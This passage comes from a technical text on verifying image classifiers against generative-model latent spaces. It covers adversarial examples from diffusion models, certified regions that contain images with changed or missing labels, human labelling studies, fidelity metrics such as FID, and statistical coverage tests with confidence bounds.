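Recent attacks apply the same search to much more realistic generators. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes DiffAttack, which runs a diffusion model's deterministic sampler backwards to find a latent for a photograph. It then changes that latent to raise the classifier's loss, with additional terms in the objective to preserve the picture's structure. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches the latent space of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. It uses gradients from a substitute classifier, and the resulting images are meant to fool other classifiers too.

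*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) instead steers the denoising process towards images that the classifier gets wrong. Huang and Tang report that it can produce an unlimited number of natural-looking adversarial examples. *NatADiff* (2025) steers towards the places where two classes meet. Its images contain more features of the wrong class as they approach the classifier's decision boundary, so the true label of some apparent errors may be in doubt. *SCOOTER* (2025) is therefore useful here because it provides a framework for people to evaluate unrestricted adversarial examples, including those from three diffusion attacks.

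Such examples show that a realistic generator can still produce images that classifiers get wrong, but these images do not always belong to the range of one fixed generator. *TRAIL* (2025) changes the diffusion model's weights during each attack, so a certificate for the original model would not cover images from the altered one, even if they looked equally natural.

The isoperimetric limits also apply to diffusion models if the sampler is deterministic and starts from normal noise. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates a 512 by 512 pixel image from a starting vector of 16,384 random numbers, which typically has length 128. If a classifier mislabels 1% of the images for some prompt, half of the starting vectors lie within a distance of 2.33 of one that produces a mislabeled image. That distance is less than 2% of their typical length.

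### Errors just off the range

A universal certificate rules out every misclassification that the generator can produce from the certified region, however rare. This is an advantage over sampling, as the two spheres show. But it does not rule out errors an attacker creates by changing the pixels of a generated image, since the altered image almost always lies outside the generator's range.

Errors outside the generator's range can be much closer to the original image than any within it. For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, Fawzi and colleagues measured the pixel change needed to alter the answer on a quarter of the generated images. The change needed was about 30 times smaller when the altered images could leave the GAN's range than when they had to stay within it. For the adversarially trained classifier, it was about 4 times smaller.

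The dimension of the classifier's regions may be part of the reason. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) studies a network's "perceptual manifolds", the regions of image space that it confidently assigns to each class. Across a wide range of models, the distance from a random image to such a region shrinks as the region's dimension grows. A high-dimensional region for a wrong class may therefore be close to a generated 7 in pixel space, even if no latent move from Z reaches it.

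In theory, one can protect against these changes by replacing each input with the nearest generated image before classifying it. Suppose that any two generated images with different answers are at least r apart in pixel distance. Fawzi and colleagues prove that the modified classifier then gives any image less than r/2 from a generated image the same answer as that generated image. If an image x′ is less than r/2 from a generated image G(z), the generated image nearest to x′ is also less than r/2 from it. The two generated images are therefore less than r apart and must have the same answer.

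But finding the nearest generated image exactly is difficult. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* recounts that Defense-GAN, which uses a GAN to remove adversarial noise from inputs, failed against an attack that searched the generator's range. A latent-space certificate does not supply r either. It covers the vectors near z, but a distant latent vector may produce almost the same image as z does, and the classifier may classify that image differently.

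## Generated images with a different true label, or none

The errors in the previous section all leave the true label unchanged. But a latent space that contains 3s often also contains 8s, sometimes close by, so a region centred on a 3 may include some 8s. If it does, a classifier that reads both digits correctly must change its answer inside the region, and a proof that its answer never changes there shows that it misclassifies some of the images.

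### From a 3 to an 8

Let z₀ be a latent vector whose image is a clear 3, and z₁ one whose image is a clear 8. The vectors (1 − t)·z₀ + t·z₁ form a straight path between them. As t rises from 0 to 1, the open left side of the 3 closes. Suppose that people read the image as a 3 for t up to 0.45 and as an 8 from 0.55 onwards, but cannot tell which digit it is for values between these.

If engineers certify part of this path with 3 as the intended label, an image on that part may have 3 as its true label, a different true label, or none. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes these cases with a labelling oracle O, which returns an image's true label, or a "garbage class" if the image has none. Experiments use the majority answer of a group of people in place of O.

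Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an image valid if a person can confidently assign it a label from the task's domain. By this definition, a crudely edited picture of a dog is valid for an animal classifier as long as people recognise the dog, while a sharp photograph of a car is invalid.

### Certified to be wrong

Suppose a verifier has proved that the classifier f gives the same answer throughout the certified region Z, and that Z contains one vector whose image is truly a 3 and another whose image is truly an 8. The proof then guarantees that f misclassifies at least one of these two images, because the same answer cannot be correct for both. This is true however accurate f is elsewhere and however realistic the generator's images are.

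In the example, a proof that f outputs 3 for t from 0 to 0.4 covers only images that people read as 3s. A proof for t from 0 to 0.7 is worse, because it also covers the 8s between 0.55 and 0.7, about a fifth of the certified path, and f is wrong on all of them. A classifier that is right on every labelled image switches from 3 to 8 between 0.45 and 0.55, so it would fail verification up to 0.7. The counterexample the verifier returns might be an 8 that the classifier labelled correctly. An engineer who ranked classifiers by certified path length would therefore choose f over this classifier.

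Certified latent radii have the same limit. If an image with a different true label lies at a latent distance of 0.5 from z, any certified radius above 0.5 around z guarantees that f misclassifies that image. The verifier cannot detect this error because its calculation uses f, G and the intended label, but not O.

### Pixel balls that contain two digits

Tramèr and colleagues showed that this happens with published certificates. They studied invariance-based adversarial examples, which are small changes to an image that alter its true label but not the classifier's answer. Ordinary adversarial examples change the answer and leave the true label the same.

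They used a program to alter 100 MNIST test digits. For each one, it searched the training set for the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and changed the test digit to resemble it. No pixel could change by more than 0.4. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand under the same limit. Forty people then labelled the results. The program's edits changed the label people gave in 37% of cases, and the hand edits did so in 88%.

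Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier on these images. For 87% of MNIST test digits, the classifier is proven to return the correct label after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the program's 100 images, it returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but the changes it covers can turn an image of one digit into an image of another.

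Robust training made the problem worse. On the altered digits whose label had changed under a limit of 0.3, a classifier with no defence agreed with people 33% of the time, while one trained to resist pixel changes of up to 0.3 never did. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training data improved agreement, but classifiers trained against large pixel changes still did worse than the undefended one.

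The problem did not show up in ordinary test accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that MNIST's centred, straightened digits include few borderline shapes, so a classifier can ignore meaningful changes and still score well on the test set.

Constructing a distance under which every image is closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different label is provably as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a distance, one could label any image by its nearest labelled neighbour. This applies to latent distances too. Latent regions may even be more likely than pixel balls to contain images with different true labels, because latent moves tend to alter meaningful features such as the tail of an 8.

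### Correcting a share certificate for wrong labels

A share certificate states that f returns the intended label c on at least a share 1 − δ of latent draws. Let η be the share of draws whose image does not truly have the label c, either because it has another label or because it has none. If f returns c and c is the true label, f is right. At least one of these conditions fails on at most a share δ + η of draws, so

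Pr over z ~ p [ f(G(z)) = O(G(z)) ] ≥ 1 − δ − η.

With δ = 0.01 and η = 0.04, f is right on at least 95% of draws and at most 97%, although the certificate gives 99%. The upper limit holds because c is not the true label on 4% of draws. On those draws, f can be right only by returning something other than c, which it does on at most 1% of all draws. If all of the 4% had another label, a perfect classifier would return c on only 96% of draws and would not get the certificate.

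This calculation counts every answer on an unlabelled image as wrong. If the η of 0.04 consists of 0.01 for images with another label and 0.03 for images with none, the accuracy on the labelled images alone is at least 1 − (0.01 + 0.01)/0.97, or 97.9%.

Both shares must refer to the same latent draws. If η is 4% over the whole latent distribution but the certificate covers a region with only 20% of the draws, all the wrongly labelled images could lie in that region and make up 20% of its draws.

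Estimating η requires people to label a random sample of generated images. Fijalkow and Gupta's check of 100 digits is consistent with an η between roughly 1% and 10%, so with δ = 0.01 the guaranteed accuracy could be between 89% and 98%. If η is about 4%, measuring it to within one percentage point takes around 1,500 labelled images.

### Curves whose label a program can recompute

For some artificial tasks, a program can compute the label after every latent move. Kindermans and Staats (2022) built such a dataset, Squiggles, in *When adversarial examples are excusable*. Each picture shows a curve on a 60 by 60 pixel grid, and the task is to decide whether the curve crosses itself. In the main version, 1,200 latent numbers determine a sum of sine waves, which gives 100 points along the curve. A geometry program joins the points with straight lines and checks for a crossing. Each pixel's brightness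 depends on its distance from the nearest point.

They trained a standard image network on 66 million of these pictures, and it classified 98.75% of test pictures correctly. They then attacked the network using a gradient search in latent space, with nine limits on the distance moved, from 0.01875 to 4.8. After each attack they recomputed the true label, and counted an error only if the network's prediction differed from the new label.

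| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.75% |
| Latent moves of length up to 0.075 (the most damaging limit) | 94.8% |
| Pixel changes of Euclidean length up to 0.15 | 12.86% |

Longer latent moves reduced accuracy less. They changed the true label more often, but they also tended to produce curves that were easier to classify. On 120-by-120-pixel images, the strongest latent attack lowered accuracy only from 99.59% to 98.62%.

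Kindermans and Staats also used latent searches to estimate how far each picture was from a change of true label. They found a change within 0.01875, the smallest distance they tried, for 6% of ordinary test pictures and 53% of pictures that the network misclassified. So if a verifier proved that the network's answer stays constant within that distance for more than about 94% of the ordinary test pictures, it would also have proved that the network makes errors.

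Some of the errors the latent attacks found may be unavoidable. The geometry program works with exact coordinates, but the network receives only pixels, so two strands that just touch can look the same as two that just miss. Kindermans and Staats report that the misclassified curves from latent attacks look ambiguous to people too. They do not expect equally good results on natural photographs, where labels are less clear and training data is much scarcer.

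### Why unlabelled images appear between classes

A continuous path joins any two points in a ball or box of latent vectors. A neural-network generator is continuous, so it turns that path into a continuous path of images. If there is a gap between images of shoes and images of shirts, every path from a shoe to a shirt must cross it. So if the images generated from a certified region include both shoes and shirts, they also include some that are neither.

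*Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (Tanielian, Issenhuth et al., 2020) uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to bound how often a GAN must produce such images. A slightly tighter version of its bound for two classes can be derived in three steps. Suppose a recognisable shoe and a recognisable shirt are always at least D apart in pixel distance, and the generator has Lipschitz constant L. Let α be the share of draws that give a recognisable item, and suppose half of these items are shoes and half are shirts.

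1. A latent vector that gives a shoe and one that gives a shirt must be at least D/L apart, because the image changes by at most L per unit of latent distance.
2. The shoes have probability α/2, so by the isoperimetric inequality, at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(α/2) + D/L) of draws lie within D/L of a shoe.
3. Apart from a set of probability zero, none of these draws gives a shirt, so their share is at most 1 − α/2. Rearranging gives α ≤ 2Φ(−D/(2L)).

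The share of draws that are neither shoes nor shirts is therefore at least 2Φ(D/(2L)) − 1. If D = 5 and L = 50, this minimum is about 4%. To reduce it to 1%, L would have to be about 200. But a steeper generator is harder to verify, because a small latent box can produce very different images.

The bound can be weak for similar digits. Changing a few pixels can turn a 3 into an 8, so D is small and nearly every image on the path may be readable. Tanielian and colleagues show that, for a fixed L and D, the upper limit on the share of realistic images falls towards zero as the number of separate classes grows. A GAN trained on MNIST produced some shapes that resembled both a 0 and a 6 where its generator was steepest.

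### How unlabelled images affect a certificate

Generated images with no true label can prevent a proof from succeeding. If f returns 5 on a single unrecognisable smudge, the claim that f returns 3 throughout Z is false, even if f is right on every readable 3. Once the claim is proved, however, such images cannot make it false or weaken what it implies about readable images, which the proof also covers.

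A person therefore has to look at the counterexample. If it is a readable 3, f has made a real error. If it is an 8, the region is too large. If it is a smudge, the failure is not evidence about f's behaviour on readable digits, and engineers can remove a small box around that latent vector from the region and run the verifier again. The eight refuted digit-shearing problems in the 2026 verification competition need the same inspection, because a refutation alone does not show that people would still read the image as the original digit.

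In a share certificate, unlabelled images can raise or lower the reported figure. Suppose that 20% of draws have no label and that f is right on 90% of the others. The measured share is then 72% if f never returns the intended label on the unlabelled images, and 92% if it always does. The accuracy of f on the labelled images is 90% in both cases, so changing its answers on unlabelled images could raise the share without making it any better at reading digits.

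### How often people reject the intended label

Riccio and Tonella tested five tools that search for images a classifier gets wrong. Two of them, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, use a generator. Each tool produced 100 misclassified images starting from the digit 5, for both MNIST and a collection of photographed house numbers, and most also produced 20 starting from images of pizza. Two people from a pool of 220 assessors judged each image, and the study left out images on which they disagreed.

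On MNIST, people accepted all of Sinvad's images as handwritten digits, but only 58% still showed a 5. On house numbers, 90% were valid, and only 9% of those still showed a 5. So the classifier misclassified a readable 5 in only about 8% of the failures Sinvad reported there. Feature Perturbations kept the label more often on house numbers, where 81% of its images were valid and 46% of those still showed a 5. On pizza, all its images were valid and kept their label. Riccio and Tonella think Sinvad did worse because it does not restrict the generator's internal values to the range seen in training.

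Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, carried out a similar study with VAEs, GANs and a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their program repeatedly mutated and combined latent vectors until the classifier's answer changed. They recruited 364 assessors, two for each image. With the larger of two mutation sizes, the number of misclassified images that were valid and still showed the intended class was:

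| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| Teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| Pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

The diffusion model was much better than the other generators on CIFAR-10 and pizza, and the worst on both kinds of digit. The GANs received the intended class as an input and the diffusion model in a text prompt, but many of their images still did not belong to that class.

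None of these percentages can serve as η, because the assessors saw only misclassified images. Suppose 1% of a generator's images have changed label, and the classifier labels all of those correctly but gets 0.1% of the rest wrong. Label changes then account for 91% of the cases where its answer differs from the intended label. A low rate of label preservation among misclassified images may therefore mean that the classifier is good. Estimating η would require labeling random draws from the certified region, including those on which f returns the intended label.

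### Keeping the label constant

Class-conditional generators remove the most obvious source of label changes. If a separate generator produces only 3s, no latent path is meant to end at an 8. Paths between versions of the same digit are often harmless, since a 7 with a faint bar is still a 7. But a class may contain very different images, and Tanielian and colleagues found that a conditional GAN trained on ImageNet still produced spurious images of bubbles. Generators can also learn sloppy digits from their training data, and Kindermans and Staats note that a 7 and a 1 in MNIST can be indistinguishable.

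*Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) trains several generators to cover different parts of the data, without using class labels. On a toy dataset of separate line segments, a single generator produced points in the gaps between them, while a set of generators learned the segments separately. The gain on images was smaller. Tanielian and colleagues found that on MNIST the method raised precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, from 91.2% to 93.4%, but lowered recall, the share of real images that resemble generated ones, from 93.7% to 92.3%.

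Their remedy is truncation, which discards the latent vectors where the generator is steepest, since those often lie between classes. Discarding 20% of MNIST images this way raised precision to 93.3% and lowered recall to 91.8%. The remaining vectors may form an irregular region that is hard to specify for a verifier. Limiting each latent coordinate to its range in training keeps the region a simple box. Maryam and colleagues did this in all their searches and considered it essential for validity, yet many of their images still lost their label. Either kind of truncation can also exclude latent vectors that match real inputs.

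Shrinking the certified region lowers the risk further but loses more coverage. A box's half-width can understate how far the box reaches from its centre. A box that extends 0.5 in each direction along eight latent coordinates has corners 1.4 from its centre, so labels that stay constant along each axis may still change near a corner.

People can check the region directly, but only at a finite number of points. If 300 random images all show the intended digit, η is below 1% with 95% confidence. If 0.5% of the region's images were really 8s, a sample of 300 would miss all of them 22% of the time. On a single path, a person can look at 100 evenly spaced images and find where the label changes, but a grid over eight latent coordinates, with ten values for each, would contain 100 million images.

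Assessors also disagree with each other. In Riccio and Tonella's study, the two assessors agreed on whether an image was valid for only about three-quarters of the house-number images. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) gives evaluators an "unsure" option and reports how often they choose it, which is better than forcing them to choose a label or discarding the images they disagree on. The time needed for labelling limits such studies. For *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026), two machine-learning researchers marked images with structural faults, and the number of images varied between datasets because the work was so slow.

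A second classifier can label far more images, and a verifier can prove that this classifier agrees with f throughout Z. But if the two classifiers learned from the same data, both may misclassify an unusual 8 as a 3. An ordinary digit classifier also has no "none" class, so it assigns a digit to every smudge.

Automated validity checkers address that second problem by measuring how well a VAE represents an image. In Riccio and Tonella's study, the checkers matched human judgements of validity 78% of the time on average, but they do not check labels. On the ImageNet task, they accepted every image, although people rejected 40% of the Sinvad images whose validity they agreed on. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) warns that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 can assign higher probability to images of house numbers than to images of the objects it was trained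 on.

A judge is more useful for selecting images than for deciding their labels. Engineers can search Z for images on which the judge is least confident or disagrees with the intended label, and show those to people. This finds label changes more efficiently than random sampling, though η must still come from a random sample. Where a program can calculate the label from the latent vector, as with Squiggles, no judge is needed. For the taxiing controller, the intended answer is known exactly because the aircraft's position is an input to the generator, but a learned generator may still draw the runway as seen from a different position.

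## Testing coverage on held-out real data

Inspecting generated images can reveal wrong labels, but not which real images the generator leaves out. To find those, engineers must count how many real images held out from the generator's training have a close match in the certified region. With enough images, the count gives an upper limit, at a stated confidence level, on the uncovered share of the real distribution P.

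### Perturbation sets learned from pairs

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, defined what it means for a generator to capture real changes to an image, and measured it. Their generator G(z, x) takes a latent vector z and an original image x, and returns an altered version of x. It is a conditional VAE that learns from pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is a real altered version of x, such as the same room under a different lamp. The learned perturbation set of x is

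S(x) = { G(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

Another network shifts and scales the latent space to suit each x, so ‖z‖ here measures distance from the centre in standard deviations.

A perturbation set has the "necessary subset" property for a pair if it contains some image within δ of x̃. It has the "sufficient likelihood" property if x̃ has at least a stated average probability when z is drawn at random from the ball. A universal certificate needs only the necessary subset property. Likelihood matters for a share certificate, because a real change that the generator rarely produces could fall entirely within the failing share.

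### What the theorems assume

Wong and Kolter prove that training a conditional VAE well enough leads to both properties. For the necessary subset property, consider one pair (x, x̃). The encoder gives a normal distribution of latent vectors for the pair, and e is the mean squared distance between x̃ and the images decoded from it. Let Kᵢ/2 be a limit on how far the encoder's distribution diverges from the prior in latent coordinate i. Then for any α between 0 and 1 there is a latent vector z with

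‖z‖ ≤ B·r + √(ΣKᵢ) and ‖G(z, x) − x̃‖² ≤ e/(1 − α),

where r is the radius that contains a share 1 − α of draws from a standard normal, and B is a constant that falls towards 1 as the Kᵢ shrink.

A share 1 − α of the encoder's draws lie within r standard deviations of its centre. If all of those draws gave a squared error above e/(1 − α), the mean over all draws would exceed e, which contradicts the definition of e. So at least one of them gives a squared error of at most e/(1 − α), which is the error limit. The limit on ‖z‖ also accounts for the distance between the encoder's centre and the prior's.

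The theorem applies to a pair only if the loss on that pair is low. Training lowers the average loss over the training pairs, but the loss can still be large on a few of those pairs or on new ones.

The required radius can also be larger than the one used. For a set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average divergence was 69.3 and the generator had about 500 latent coordinates. For a pair with that divergence, √(ΣKᵢ) is at least √(2 × 69.3), or 11.8. With α = 0.5, r is 22.4, so the theorem guarantees an error of no more than 2e only if the radius is at least 34. Wong and Kolter used a radius of 28. A good match may well exist within that radius, but confirming this requires measurements on real images.

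A companion theorem bounds the average error over the whole ball, but this bound has an extra factor that grows exponentially with the Kᵢ. Neither theorem bounds the largest error in the ball, so S(x) may also contain images unlike any real change.

### The measured errors

Wong and Kolter measured the distance from each altered test image to its perturbation set. They started from the encoder's latent vector and improved it with 50 steps of gradient search. The errors below are squared differences per pixel value, averaged over the test set.

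| Data | Changes | Best match | Random image from the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation, scaling and shifts | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 corruptions, including fog, snow and blur | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Photographs of indoor scenes | 25 lighting conditions | 0.006 | 0.049 |

The MNIST row is not comparable with the others. The MNIST pixel values cannot run from 0 to 1, because the largest reported error is above 1.

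If the CIFAR-10 values run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.005 over 3,072 colour values corresponds to a Euclidean distance of about 3.9. Images that differ by this error look closely matched, but the distance is well beyond the radius of 1.0 that earlier methods certify on little more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. The average error also does not determine coverage, because an average of 0.005 could come from an error of 0.0025 on 95% of images and 0.0525 on the other 5%.

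These errors are for the full radius of 28, but the certified radii are much smaller. Wong and Kolter certified classifiers by randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the latent vector many times and takes the classifier's most frequent prediction. With the largest noise level, they certified 39.4% of test images to a latent radius of 3.9, and none to 10.2. Half of the real corruptions have encodings longer than 3.9, and a quarter have encodings longer than 10.2. A radius of 5 contains all the defocus blur and motion blur but leaves out snow, fog and frost. A coverage test must therefore search for matches only inside the certified region, even if the generator can produce closer ones outside it.

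### Proofs over learned perturbation sets

*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* replaces smoothing with a deterministic verifier. It applies the same theorems to every real pair, although the match can still be poor for some pairs when the average loss is low.

Its certified regions are also small. For sheared digits, the verifier certified 76 of 100 test images at a latent radius of 0.1, four at 0.2 and none at 0.5. With a single latent coordinate, a region of radius 0.1 contains only 8% of draws from the prior, and with more coordinates it contains less. If real shears are spread over the latent space as the prior assumes, most of their encodings fall outside the certified region.

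The paper acknowledges that the theorems' assumptions "may not hold in practice" and proposes having people validate both the learned changes and the verifier's counterexamples. But neither check can reveal a type of image the generator never makes.

### Fidelity scores

Researchers usually evaluate generators with scores that compare a sample of generated images with a sample of real ones. To compute the common scores, they pass both samples through a feature network, often one trained on ImageNet, and compare the resulting features.

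The Fréchet inception distance (FID) fits a normal distribution to each set of features and computes

FID = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + Tr(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P Σ_Q)^½),

where μ_P and μ_Q are the mean features of the real and generated images, Σ_P and Σ_Q are their covariance matrices, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower is better. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, object that this single number does not separate realism from variety. It also ignores everything except means and covariances. Suppose that a feature equals 0 on 98% of real images, 10 on 1% and −10 on 1%. A generator whose images all have a value of 1.41 or −1.41, in equal numbers, matches the mean of 0 and the variance of 2. Its FID on this feature is a perfect 0, though it never produces a value that occurs in real images.

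Precision measures how realistic generated images are, and recall measures how much of the variety in real images they capture. Precision is the share of generated images whose features fall inside at least one ball around a real image's features, where each ball extends to that image's k-th nearest real neighbour. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around generated images. The size of each ball depends on how far apart the sampled images are, not on any certified radius. Naeem and colleagues point out that a few stray generated images produce very large balls, and real images inside them count as covered even if no generated image is close.

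Naeem and colleagues proposed density and coverage as replacements for precision and recall. Density is the average number of real images' balls that contain a generated image, divided by k, so it can exceed 1. Coverage is the share of real images whose ball contains at least one generated image. They show that when the two distributions are identical, the expected coverage is about 1 − 2^(−k) for large samples of equal size. With k = 5 and 10,000 images of each kind, that is 96.9%, so a perfect generator appears to miss 3% of real images. Drawing ten times as many generated images would raise coverage to over 99.99% without changing the generator.

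Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of such scores, including precision/recall and density/coverage but not FID, on artificial distributions with known correct results. Every score failed many of the tests. In one test, the distributions were two hypercubes that shared 20% of their volume. No score came close to 20%, and all of them kept changing as the samples grew beyond 1,000 points. Every score also failed a test in which the distributions differed greatly in one coordinate but agreed in many others. A generator that reproduces a runway well but omits glare could present a similar problem.

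Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of these scores can establish whether a generator is good in absolute terms. They accept that an imperfect score can still be useful, for instance to compare generators, if users know where it fails. They respond to the objection that their distributions are unrealistically simple by arguing that a score that fails on simple cases is unlikely to work on complex ones.

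Even a score that passed all these tests would not bound the uncovered share. It would measure distance between features, which does not limit how much the classifier's answer can change, and it would compare real images with the generator's whole output instead of the certified region. The calibrated score of Salvy and colleagues has the same two limitations, although its scale is easier to interpret.

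### A coverage test with a confidence level

A simpler test gives a bound because it uses the certificate's region and radii. Suppose engineers have certified a latent region for each of the digit classifier f's ten labels, with a certified radius r(z) around each generated image G(z).

1. Draw n real images at random from the inputs that f will receive, and have people label them.
2. For each image x, search the region certified for its label for a latent vector z with ‖x − G(z)‖ ≤ r(z).
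3. Count the misses, meaning the images for which the search finds no such z. Call their number k.
4. Find the uncovered share p at which k or fewer misses would occur with a probability of exactly 5%.

The equation for the last step is

Σ from i = 0 to k of C(n, i)·pⁱ·(1 − p)^(n−i) = 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of n. Its solution is the exact binomial upper bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound. If the true uncovered share were larger than this, so few misses would occur less than 5% of the time.

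With no misses, the equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is close to 3/n. For 3,000 images it gives 0.0998%. Engineers can then state, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.1% of P is uncovered. Misses raise the limit as follows:

| Misses among 3,000 images | Observed share | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.57% |
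| 30 | 1.00% | 1.36% |
| 90 | 3.00% | 3.57% |

The search in step 2 does not have to find the closest image, because getting stuck can only make it count a covered image as a miss, which can only raise the limit. Wong and Kolter's gradient search is good enough, so the test does not need the verifier that Katz and colleagues used to measure recall. For a controller, the search must also keep to the aircraft's actual position and heading.

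To certify an image by smoothing, Wong and Kolter classify versions of it made from 10,000 random latent vectors and use a one-sided binomial bound to compute a lower limit on the share that receive the most common label. They do not apply such a bound to the reconstruction distances, which they report only as averages. Since the typical distance on CIFAR-10 is 3.9, the number of misses at a pixel radius of 1.0 would probably be far higher than in any row of the table.

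### Conditions on the sample

The bound assumes n independent draws from P. The lighting test set has 750 images, but they come from only 30 independent scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions, and images of the same scene tend to succeed or fail together. One can instead take one image at random from each scene, and with n = 30 and no misses the limit is 9.5%. Treating all 750 images as independent would give a limit of 0.4% if there were no misses. Successive frames from a taxiing aircraft's camera are also correlated, so 3,000 frames from ten runs are closer to ten draws than to 3,000.

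Engineers must also fix the sample size in advance. Suppose they find one miss in 3,000 images and then draw another 1,750, because one miss in 4,750 would still give a limit of 0.1%. Drawing more images only when the first sample fails gives them two chances to pass. If the true uncovered share is 0.1%, they would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

The certified region and the radii must not depend on the sample either, since anyone can enlarge a region until it covers the images at hand. An exception is a single threshold set at the largest value in a fresh sample. Wong and Kolter set ε to the greatest encoding length in a validation set. If nothing else depends on that set, the zero-miss formula still applies, because the probability that more than a share p of new cases exceed the largest of n draws is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. Their CIFAR-10 validation set contains 1,000 original images with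 12 corruptions each. So, with 95% confidence, at most 0.3% of new originals have a corrupted version whose encoding is longer than ε. This limits the length of the encodings, not the pixel distance to the decoded images.

If engineers retrain the generator after a failed test, they need new images for the next test, because the old ones have already influenced the design, even if nobody added them to the training set. If they have 20 generators finished before testing, they can test all of them on one sample by requiring 99.75% confidence for each, so that the chances of error add up to at most 5%. Establishing a miss rate of at most 0.1% when no misses are observed then takes about 6,000 images instead of 3,000.

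### Comparison with ordinary test accuracy

One could test f directly on the same 3,000 labelled images, without a generator or a verifier. If f classifies all of them correctly, its error rate on P is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This is a serious objection to the procedure, because the direct test never gives a looser upper bound on average error. The certificate guarantees the right answer on every covered image, so any errors f makes on the sample must be among the misses. If there are 30 misses and f is wrong on three of them, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.36% from the certificate and 0.26% from the direct test.

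An average error rate of 0.1% over P offers little protection against an attacker who chooses the inputs, since they can submit one of the failing images every time. The certificate rules out errors on every image within the certified radius of any image generated from the region, including images that nobody has sampled, so an attacker must find an input outside that set to cause an error.

Two classifiers with similar accuracy can differ greatly in certified robustness. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* compares a digit classifier trained by invariant risk minimisation, which looks for patterns that hold across several training environments, with one trained on adversarial examples. They scored 97.8% and 97.0% on ordinary test digits, and 78.7% and 79.5% on generated shears. For a latent radius of 0.1, the verifier certified 37.0% of digits for the first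 classifier and 73.8% for the second. These figures count only completed proofs, so some of the difference may come from proofs that the verifier could not finish. But neither accuracy test indicated a difference this large. In a more extreme case, Gilmer and colleagues' network for concentric spheres had errors close to typical points, but random tests found none of them.

Coverage is also easier than accuracy to measure again when the inputs change. Suppose the digit classifier moves to a second sorting office, where people write differently. Testing accuracy again requires new labels, but testing coverage can be done with unlabelled images by searching all ten certified regions for each one. If 3,000 images produce no misses, f is right on at least 99.9% of the new handwriting, with 95% confidence, provided that every image matched to a digit's region really shows that digit. Someone has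 to check that condition on labelled examples, because a new style of 1 might closely resemble the generated 7s.

For a controller, the certificate can support a claim about a whole run. Suppose the proof shows that the aircraft stays on the runway whenever every camera image is covered, and at most 0.1% of the images in its runs are uncovered. If each run has 16 steering updates, at most 1.6% of runs contain an uncovered image, even if uncovered images cluster. The sampled images must come from runs steered by this controller, since a different controller would visit other positions. Testing the controller directly would require judging complete runs, because a small steering error can be harmless in one position and dangerous in another.

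The certificate gives no guarantee for uncovered images. The bound limits how common they are in P but does not identify them, and an attacker may be able to find them. They could all come from one rare condition. If 0.05% of images show snow on the runway, the generator could omit snow entirely, and a random sample of 3,000 real images would still have a 22% chance of containing none. To show that at most 0.1% of snow images are uncovered, engineers would need about 3,000 independent images of snow, with no misses. Showing that at most one in a million images across all of P is uncovered would take about three million images, however small a region of latent space the verifier had to analyse.

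## Bounds that carry a certificate from generated to real distributions

A coverage test checks real images one at a time. Another approach is to compare the whole real distribution P with the whole generated distribution Q. Both are distributions over image-label pairs, where a real image has its true label and a generated image has its intended label. A transfer bound is an inequality showing that if P and Q are close enough, a low error rate on Q implies a low error rate on P. To be useful, the bound needs a distance between distributions that is small for good generators and that engineers can measure.

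### Total variation and KL divergence

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set:

TV(P, Q) = max over sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if some set contains everything from one and nothing from the other. Now let A be the set of pairs (x, y) that the classifier f gets wrong, so that f(x) ≠ y. Then P(A) is the error rate on real images and Q(A) the error rate on generated ones. They differ by at most the total variation distance, so

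error under P ≤ error under Q + TV(P, Q).

In the wet-runway example, 3% of real images show glare and the generator never produces it. If Q reproduced the other 97% exactly, the total variation distance would be 0.03. The controller makes no errors on Q, so the bound is 3%, which is also its actual error rate.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares probability densities p and q:

KL(P‖Q) = mean over x ~ P of log( p(x) / q(x) ).

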